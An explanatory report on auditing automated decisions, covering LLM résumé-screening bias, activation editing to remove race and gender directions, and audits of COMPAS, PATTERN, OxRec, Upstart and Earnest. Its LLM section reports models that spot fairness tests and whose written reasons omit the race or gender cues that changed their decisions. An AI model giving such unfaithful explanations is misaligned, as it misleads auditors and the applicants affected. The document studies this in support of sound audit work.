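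When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model identical applications side by side under different names, it always declared a tie and, when asked afterward, usually identified the exercise as a fairness test. The same happened when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests with candidates of varying quality. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

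Their prompts were minimal, so they did not test what happens when an employer adds company details. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with an audit of three models that used weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit. It found that race and gender bias stayed very small. The 12-point gaps from 2025 may therefore not apply to current models.

| Study | Cue changed | Outcome | Group favoured |
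|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Name | Phone interview | White candidates, men |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Name | Phone interview | Black candidates and women, or neither |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronoun, or college | Interview | Black candidates, women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese name | Score | Women |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, hobbies | Choice and score | Chinese and Caucasian men |
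| Gerszberg and colleagues | Name or pronoun | Hiring; pay | Women for hiring, mostly men for pay |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronoun and wording | Salary estimate | Men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, decision, ranking | No significant difference |

### What the written reasons leave out

In the tests where the commercial models' decisions were biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender. They found none, either with keywords or with a second check by GPT-4o. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with a reasoning mode that developers had specifically trained. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of the 63.

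In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. The explanation for Williams described a government and military background as transferable, while the one for Baker counted it as a weakness. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automates the search for such omissions. A language model proposes factors that might affect a decision, and the software writes paired applications to test each one. It reports any factor that significantly changes decisions but appears in the stated reasons for no more than 30 per cent of the reversed decisions. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, they found unmentioned effects of about 3 to 5 points,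 favouring women and Black candidates. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12 per cent of the reversed decisions.

Models sometimes mention such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 did so in 6 per cent. But a mention does not prove that the factor influenced the decision, and Grok sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's background and called it irrelevant. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at greater length, did not disclose the reasons for its loan decisions any more than a similar model without that training.

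An auditor can therefore use a stated reason as a lead. A model writing that it marked someone down for being a woman gives the auditor strong grounds to investigate, but reasons that never mention sex are no evidence that sex played no part. Harmless reasons such as "limited experience" need the same caution, and an auditor can test them by changing the experience and running the application again. A lender that copied a language model's reasons into an adverse action notice without such a test could not show that they were the factors it had considered.

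### Finding race and gender inside the model

As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers called activations for every word or part of a word. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found those patterns and neutralised them using a method called affine concept editing.

They first gave each open-weight model invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave a direction that tracks race, and another that tracks gender. They scaled each direction so that numbers with a naturally wide spread would not dominate it. Next they found the midpoint between the two groups along the direction. Finally, as the model read real résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

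$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)u$$

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction with its length set to 1, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If white candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, and the rest of their content stays the same. The edit applies to race and gender together, at every layer and every word.

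The method cut the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on the college test, although the directions came from unrelated scenarios. That supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college. The method needs no information about real applicants' race.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral's score by 0.1 points, Gemma-2's by 0.5, and the two Gemma-3 models' by 1.1 and 3.7. With the realistic prompt, it also lowered Mistral's acceptance rate from 40 to 33 per cent and raised that of the smaller Gemma-3 from 54 to 67. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But raising the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged half of the candidates by 12 points would raise the overall rate by only 6, and also correcting an equally large gender gap would bring the total increase to 12.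 The smaller Gemma-3's rise of 13.5 points suggests that the edit also made the model more lenient in general.

Activations can also help find problems. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models can represent the expertise of demographic groups differently even when tests of their answers find no bias, and that shifting these representations changes hiring rates. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a similar test for credit decisions, which adds a race direction to the model's activations and counts how many decisions change. Such a test can warn an auditor that a model might become biased under another prompt, but it does not establish that the model has treated any applicant differently. Karvonen and Marks tried to use internal signals to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, and got inconsistent results.

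All this work requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and the ability to read and change its activations while it runs. An employer can get both by running an open-weight model on its own computers. An employer that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through the developer's online interface lacks this access, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out, so an auditor would need the developer's cooperation. A paired experiment requires only permission to submit résumés to the deployed system, with the employer's real prompt and settings.

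## Recidivism scores in use

Courts, prisons and probation services have used recidivism scores for years, so auditors can compare the scores with what people later did. Three tools have had thorough audits, each with a different level of access. Journalists and academics studied COMPAS without seeing its formula. The US Justice Department publishes the formula of its prison tool, PATTERN, and reviews the results. A Dutch government inspectorate read the source code of OxRec, a probation tool.

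### COMPAS from the outside

ProPublica, a US non-profit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 18,000 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its journalists limited the data to people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who committed a new offence within two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016), they treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

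| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Scored 5 or more, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Scored below 5, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Scored below 5, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to score 5 or more. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied in July 2016 that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. It also argued that false positive rates are no use to an official assessing a defendant, because the official knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Both sets of figures can be right, because a score that is equally reliable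 for two groups will generally have different false positive rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Northpointe's argument applies better to a judge reading a single score than to a county deciding whether to use the tool.

In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica's two-year file also wrongly included reoffenders with less than two years of records after their screening. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. It also made the predictive values in the table too high, but it hardly changed the error rates, because ProPublica calculated those separately among people who reoffended and people who did not.

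Besides error rates, ProPublica reported a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. In it, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, which suggested that race, or a close proxy for it, affected the formula.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), after trying to reconstruct part of the formula from ProPublica's data. The lowest scores at each age probably belong to people with little or no criminal history, so they show how age contributes to the score. That contribution followed a curve, although Northpointe had described the formula as linear. The team subtracted it from each score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history. Adding race as a predictor made little difference.

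A regression can attribute an effect of age to race if it uses broad age groups. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups, with the middle group covering ages 25 to 45. Suppose a score falls by one point for every five years of age and does not depend on race. If Black defendants in the middle group are 31 on average and white defendants are 36, Black defendants in that group will score one point higher on average, and the regression will attribute the difference to race.

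If Rudin and colleagues are right, Black defendants in Broward County got higher scores because they were younger and had longer records, and there is less reason to suspect that COMPAS treated two people with the same age and record differently. That explanation does not remove the gap in error rates. The team found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Knowing the formula would not settle whether courts are justified in using age and recorded arrests despite that gap.

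The team lacked many of the defendants' answers when it reconstructed the COMPAS formula, so a different formula might fit the same scores. It also found people with long criminal records but low scores. Their data may contain entry errors, or COMPAS may have used information that the team could not see.

The company, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, said in 2018 that its recidivism score uses only six inputs and that most of the assessment's 137 questions measure a person's needs. *Setting the Record Straight* (2020), by two of its researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, disputed Rudin and colleagues' description of the tool. But the company kept the score's weights secret, as the Wisconsin court had allowed in *Loomis*, so outsiders could not check its corrections either.

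### PATTERN and differential prediction

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and to review and publish it every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN, affects how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who remain at minimum or low risk earn 5 more. People at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before using their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

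PATTERN is a points-based risk score, with separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. On the men's general version, a 35-year-old with 8 points on the federal criminal history scale gets 21 points for age and 24 for his record. He loses 2 for a high-school diploma and 6 for completing three prison programmes. If he scores zero on everything else, his total is 37, which is low risk. Without the programmes he would score 43, which is medium risk.

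Although the card was published, the first annual review, in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the developers had scored and coded the items. The department then rebuilt the tool as version 1.3. According to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, a digest of NPR reporting, mathematical errors and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category.

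The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The reviewers worked out each person's PATTERN score at their last assessment before release and counted new arrests and returns to prison over three years. The four versions had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776, so they ranked people fairly well. But a tool can rank people well within every group and still give the same score to people with different risks. The review's counts for men on the general version yield these reoffending rates:

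| Risk category | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk. Only 34 Native American men were in the minimum category, so that figure is unreliable.

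Because the categories are broad, the reviewers also compared people with the same exact score. This is a test for differential prediction, meaning that the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. They fitted a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s+c_g$$

Here *p* is the probability of reoffending, *s* is the PATTERN score, and *c* is an adjustment for group *g*, set at zero for white people. If people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group, every adjustment should be close to zero. For Black men on the general version, the adjustment multiplies the odds of reoffending by 0.71. At a score where a white man has a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, a Black man has about a 42 per cent chance. Averaged over all scores, the difference is 6.6 percentage points.

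The next table gives each group's average difference from white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6* | −7.9* | +4.9* | +1.6* |
| Hispanic | −4.3* | −4.4* | +1.3* | +0.9 |
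| Native American | +12.5* | +11.1* | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Asian | −9.3* | −9.9 | −2.1 | −3.3 |

The problem is clearest among women. Black and white women had almost the same average score on the general version, 20.5 and 20.3, but 27 per cent of Black women and 34 per cent of white women reoffended. The overprediction for Black women had grown from 6.9 points to 7.9 since the previous review.

This test and the false positive rate give opposite results for the violent version of PATTERN. Black men were more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score, so PATTERN underpredicted their risk. But among men who were not rearrested for violence, it rated 47 per cent of Black men and 29 per cent of white men as medium or high risk. Black men had a higher base rate of violent rearrest (25 per cent against 13), and more of them had high scores.

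All these figures rely on arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the general version overpredicts Black people's actual offending by more than the table shows, and the apparent underprediction of violence may be partly or wholly false. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction to use instead of arrests.

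An auditor can divide a gap in average PATTERN scores among the tool's items, as with the lender's linear score. On the general version, Black men averaged 42.8 points and white men 29.8. Criminal history accounts for 6.6 points of the 13-point gap, age for 4.1, and current and past violence for 1.6. The other items together contribute less than a point. Age and criminal history therefore explain most of the gap, as Rudin and colleagues argued for COMPAS.

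This breakdown does not show what causes the overprediction. The points for criminal history might be justified in both groups, or they might overstate Black men's risk because heavier policing gave these men longer records. To find out, reviewers would have to test whether each item predicts reoffending equally well in both groups.

The attorney general moved the boundaries between the risk categories in April 2022. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the planned changes would make significantly more Black and Hispanic men eligible for classes and work programmes that could lead to earlier release. Moving the boundaries changes who gets the extra credits, but the same score still corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups.

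As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list of reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, contained no review of PATTERN later than August 2024, and GAO described version 1.3 as the most recent. The missing review was due to cover the first people released after PATTERN came into use in January 2020. A separate duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025. All four published reviews scored people retrospectively, and prison staff do not score people exactly as the reviewers did. Staff count people on a waiting list for classes as participants, while the National Institute of Justice counted only those enrolled. On the general version, this changes the score by 1 point for a man and 3 for a woman.

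### OxRec's swapped formulas

Dutch probation officers write reports advising prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. From 2018 they had to complete OxRec, a risk assessment tool, for each report, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. OxRec uses 13 answers to estimate the chance of reoffending within one and two years. A two-year estimate of 30 per cent for general reoffending counts as medium risk, and 50 per cent counts as high. Researchers at Oxford University published the tool's weights, which they derived from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners.

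The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) investigated OxRec between January and October 2025. Its staff compared the source code with the published formula and found that the probation service had never calculated OxRec correctly (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, February 2026). The software used the prisoners' formula for people outside prison and the other formula for prisoners, so it set prisoners' risk too low and everyone else's too high.

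Another error cancelled out the swap for some prisoners. The software classed anyone held for less than six months as a non-prisoner, so the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, which was correct. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. The software also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571, so a drug problem multiplied the estimated rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77.

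To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran the correct and faulty calculations on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For general reoffending, the faulty calculation put 14 per cent of combinations in too low a risk category and 7 per cent in too high a one, about 21 per cent in total. For violent reoffending, the total was about 6 per cent. These percentages count every possible combination equally, including any that no defendant has ever had. The correct calculation included migration background and severe mental illness, which the Dutch version left out, so part of the 21 per cent comes from those omissions rather than from programming errors.

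Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the errors arose in the local software, without the developers' involvement. Fazel also thought the inspectorate had overstated their effect, because a simulation of 100,000 people produced an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent. But the errors could still be large for some people, and even a small error can change the category of someone close to a threshold. Neither simulation used real cases. The probation service could find out how many categories were wrong by running the correct formula on the answers it has collected since 2018.

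The probation service left out migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Instead, the software applied 30.75 per cent of that input's weight to everyone, matching the share of Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The inspectorate says the correct way to remove an input is to retrain the whole model. Retraining on Dutch data would probably improve the predictions, since OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Netherlands. But retraining without migration background could shift its effect to neighbourhood and income, as happened with race and district in the invented lender's model, whereas giving everyone the same constant avoids this.

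### The dispute over neighbourhood and income

OxRec uses a neighbourhood score and income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an organisation may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions, there is no reasonable alternative and the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had never compared OxRec with a version without these two inputs.

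The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. But an input that changes the estimate so little is also unlikely to improve it much, which weakens the case for keeping it.

The inspectorate concluded that anti-discrimination law prohibits OxRec's current use of the two inputs. It found that the probation service had not justified using these likely proxies. It did not test whether people with a migration background received higher scores, or whether they reoffended less often than others with the same score, so the size of any disparity is still unknown.

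The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary for justice told parliament that the service had repaired the swapped formulas the previous autumn. The service would check the whole program before using OxRec again and investigate the two disputed inputs. In the meantime, officers would estimate risk without the score, using safeguards such as review by a colleague.

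A new state secretary defended the inputs in March, in answers published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). The state secretary wrote that neighbourhood and income are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The probation service would remove an input only if it led to an unjustified distinction between people. This position is reasonable, but a correlation with reoffending does not by itself meet the institute's conditions.

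The state secretary also knew of no case in which a score had led to an unjustly heavy sentence. This offers little reassurance, because the ministry had said in February that nobody could tell afterwards whether the errors had changed any advice.

The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a government web page last changed on 16 February, lists the tool as "in development" and says researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, with most duties applying from August 2030 because the tool was already in use. The probation service had assumed the act did not cover OxRec, because it does not keep learning.

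### Why a readable formula was not enough

OxRec was, in principle, an interpretable model. Its weights were public, each answer raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount, and the defendant, prosecutor and judge received a report with the resulting percentages. Even so, the errors went unnoticed for about seven years because the probation service had not tested the software well enough against the formula.

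Probation officers were poorly placed to notice problems with OxRec. They could not see its weights in the software, and they had to enter their final judgement immediately after seeing its result. They were also told in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their conclusions matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases, but nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

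To find the error, someone had to compare the software with the formula it was meant to follow. An explanation method such as SHAP would not have revealed it, because SHAP would have accurately described the faulty calculation, and a list of reasons headed by age and drug use would have looked sensible.

| | Reconstruction (COMPAS) | Statistical review (PATTERN) | Inspection of the code (OxRec) |
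|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Scores and some inputs | Scores, group membership and later arrests | Source code and the intended formula |
| Can establish | A formula that fits the scores | Whether a score means the same in each group | Whether the software calculates what it should |
| Leaves open | Whether the real formula is the same | Why the score's meaning differs | Whether the intended formula is accurate or fair |

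Reading PATTERN's code would not have revealed that the tool overpredicts Black women's risk, because it has no input for race and the error shows up only when its predictions are compared with later arrests. A statistical review of OxRec might have found that its estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else, but reviewers could easily have attributed these errors to the Swedish data.

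Because OxRec's formula was public, an outsider allowed to enter a few invented cases could have found the swap by comparing the results with a hand calculation, without seeing the code. The same test is impossible for COMPAS while its weights are secret.

Settling the dispute over neighbourhood and income requires both the model and data on outcomes. An auditor has to build a version of OxRec without the two inputs and compare its accuracy with the original's on Dutch cases. The auditor also has to check whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whether or not they have a migration background, which requires data on origin that the tool deliberately leaves out.

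## Lenders under outside review

A government inspectorate found OxRec's errors by reading its code. Private lenders rarely give outsiders that much access. Upstart, a US lending platform, agreed to admit an outside monitor. Massachusetts examined the student lender Earnest's models in an investigation, and the CFPB examined those of several credit card and car lenders.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

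Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. Software turns the prediction into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if that rate is below at least one partner bank's maximum. The model uses information about education as well as credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants, but Upstart disputed this.

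That December, Upstart signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation. In it, Upstart denied all wrongdoing but accepted the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The firm had published four reports under the same title by March 2024. The second, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), describes most of the methods.

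Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also added an adjustment for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10 per cent more than the average for these colleges, the model treats them as earning 10 per cent more than the average for all colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its reports do not show whether the original complaint was correct.

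Upstart gave the monitor applicant and borrower data, a list of inputs and its pricing software. The monitor built a copy of the model to search for fairer versions, then retrained promising ones in Upstart's system. Because of confidentiality, the monitor saw generic labels instead of the inputs' names when it tested for racial proxies, and the public reports omit the approval rates and impact ratios. Readers can learn that a ratio was below 0.90, but not how far below.

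### Estimating race from names and addresses

Upstart does not record applicants' race, so the monitor used the company's estimates. These came from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

$$P(g\mid s,a)=\frac{P(g\mid s)\,P(a\mid g)}{\sum_h P(h\mid s)\,P(a\mid h)}$$

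Here *g* is a group, *s* the surname and *a* the area, and the sum runs over all groups. *P(a | g)* is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and 3 in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 100,000 of its white residents live in a certain area. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so an applicant with that surname and address has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67 per cent chance of being Black. The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in an area whatever their surname.

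An auditor can classify everyone whose probability of belonging to a group is above a cut-off, such as 80 per cent, as a member of that group. The monitor instead weighted applicants by probability, so someone with a two-thirds chance of being Black and a one-third chance of being white would count as two-thirds Black and one-third white. It left out Native American and multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for them.

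Either approach can misstate a disparity, even if every probability is correct. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two districts, and every applicant is either Black or white. Each applicant has an 80 per cent chance of being Black in the first district and a 20 per cent chance in the second. The lender approves 520 people in the first district and 680 in the second. The table gives the true and estimated impact ratios for Black applicants in two situations that fit those totals.

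| Approval within each district | True ratio | Proportional weights | Classification at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for Black and white applicants | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Black applicants' rate 20 points lower | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Proportional weights give the right answer if race makes no difference to outcomes among people with the same surname and area. If Black applicants do worse than their white neighbours, the weights understate the gap because they count some of each group's results as the other's. Classification exaggerates the gap in the first row because it treats everyone in a district as one race. The lender's totals are the same in both rows, so no calculation based on these estimates can distinguish the two situations. An auditor would need applicants' actual race, at least for a sample.

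### Disparities and proxies

The monitor investigated a gap further if it was statistically significant and exceeded a size threshold. The threshold was an impact ratio below 0.90 for approvals and a difference of more than 0.30 standard deviations between group averages for interest rates. The monitor chose a stricter ratio than the four-fifths rule because alternatives to an automated model are relatively easy to build and test. It still set a threshold so that a trivial loss for one group could not block a large gain for another. In its example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

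The monitor deliberately did not adjust for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness. Comparing only people with the same credit score would assume that the score is justified, when a different score might predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap between groups.

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022. The other groups tested had ratios above that level, and no gap in interest rates passed the threshold. Whether a disparity appears in approvals or in interest rates depends partly on the bank, since a bank with a low maximum rate refuses people whom another would approve at a high rate. Relman Colfax said that such a gap is not unusual in credit models and does not by itself prove a violation. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart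 says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor also looked for close proxies, which are inputs that help the model solely or largely because they are correlated with a protected characteristic. It first trained simple models to predict each borrower's group from Upstart's inputs. The table gives these models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predicted members who belong to the group with the share of actual members the model identifies. The age and sex figures come from Relman Colfax's third report (2022).

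| Characteristic predicted | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor considered the improvements over guessing small for race and sex but substantial for age. The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were predicting BISG estimates, and errors in those estimates make any input seem less informative about race. The age labels, by contrast, came from dates of birth.

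To investigate the age result, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the suspect inputs. The inputs still improved the predictions, so the monitor concluded that they did more than separate older borrowers from younger ones. But a 25-year-old and a 61-year-old both fall in the under-62 group, so graduation year could improve predictions within that group purely by indicating age.

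Feature attribution had a minor role. For one set of inputs unrelated to credit, Upstart calculated SHAP values for 100,000 applicants and found nearly the same average and median contributions in both age groups. This is reasonable evidence that these inputs contribute little to a gap at age 62. It does not rule out proxies formed by combinations of inputs inside the model, and the monitor acknowledged that its own tests could not rule them out either.

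On the monitor's advice, Upstart strengthened its limits on inputs that reveal age. Such a limit might make the model treat every credit account open for ten years or more as equally old.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the model's settings and measured the error and disparities of each version. It measured error with Upstart's own metric, which covers both default and early repayment. Two versions stood out:

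| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both alternative models raised the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have gained from either, because it earns a fee on each loan, while its banks and investors would have taken the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model is right about every borrower. The monitor knew this was false, and a separate check showed that all three models predicted too many defaults.

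To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the existing model's average error could vary by chance. It split the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The standard error of the average was 10 points, so the monitor treated any alternative within 10 points of the existing model as comparable. Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not. Model 2 was practically identical to the existing model at predicting default alone.

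In another test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor took this as a sign that small differences may disappear in use. However, the monitor had chosen which inputs to drop using data up to 2021, including the 2019 loans, which could have made the alternative look better than it would on new borrowers.

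Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2, though it probably would have. Instead, it asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions.

### Whether Upstart had to adopt it

Both sides accepted that Upstart should search for alternatives. The NCRC Innovation Council's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, posted on Upstart's own website, describes such searches as required by law. The two sides disagreed about how to decide whether an alternative is accurate enough.

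Upstart compares two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five sets of loans are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's are 984, 995, 1,006, 1,015 and 1,025. The existing model averages 1,000 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 1,005 falls within the monitor's range. But the alternative is worse on all five sets, by 4 to 6 points, so Upstart would find a real loss of accuracy.

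Upstart argued that the monitor's method would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. It depends on banks and investors who supply money based on those predictions, so a loss of accuracy that a traditional bank could accept may be too large for Upstart. Upstart also said that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024).

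The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter to the business. Developers tune an existing model to score well on a chosen metric, so a fairer model will often score slightly worse on it. If any drop in score rules out a fairer model, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The monitor added that some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than it had proposed. It conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

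Upstart has the better method for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor is right that this leaves open whether the loss matters, but the monitor's range is a poor measure of that because it depends on how the testing is done. With 15 test sets instead of five, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have qualified. A lender could instead decide before the search how much accuracy or profit it would give up. Upstart already has a similar limit for ordinary updates, since it usually replaces a model only if the new one is at least one point better.

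The parties never resolved the disagreement, and no court ruled on it. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and testing before every model update. It also proposed a programme of lower rates for applicants in disadvantaged areas, which the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse. The monitor's legal argument relied partly on the old Regulation B commentary. Since the 2026 rule, it would need a basis in ECOA's text or in state law.

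### The allegations against Earnest

Massachusetts used its investigative powers and state consumer protection law against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (10 July 2025). The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied and no court tested.

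The attorney general objected mainly to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used this rate to score refinancing applications until September 2017. The state alleged that the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms, but the state published no figures. It also objected to a rule, in force until June 2023, that automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card.

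According to the state, Earnest never tested its models, or the effects of particular inputs, for disparate impact. It also never tested the decisions of its human underwriters, who could override the models until 2018 and sometimes gave better terms to applicants with jobs at top law firms. Earnest allegedly designed a later model partly to reproduce earlier decisions, which would have carried any bias in those decisions into the new model.

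A better attribution method would not have fixed the alleged failure in Earnest's adverse action notices. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, omitted some of the models' educational inputs. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to explain the refusal without knowing what in the model had led to it.

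Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or college rankings in its models, or reject applicants automatically for lacking a green card. It must test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep records of the inputs, prediction and outcome for each application, and report to the state every year for three years after an initial review.

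Two of the duties concern explanation. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, although the settlement does not define "interpretable". It must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice, which is more demanding than validating a method on a sample. Such checks are much easier with a points card than with a model with several hundred inputs.

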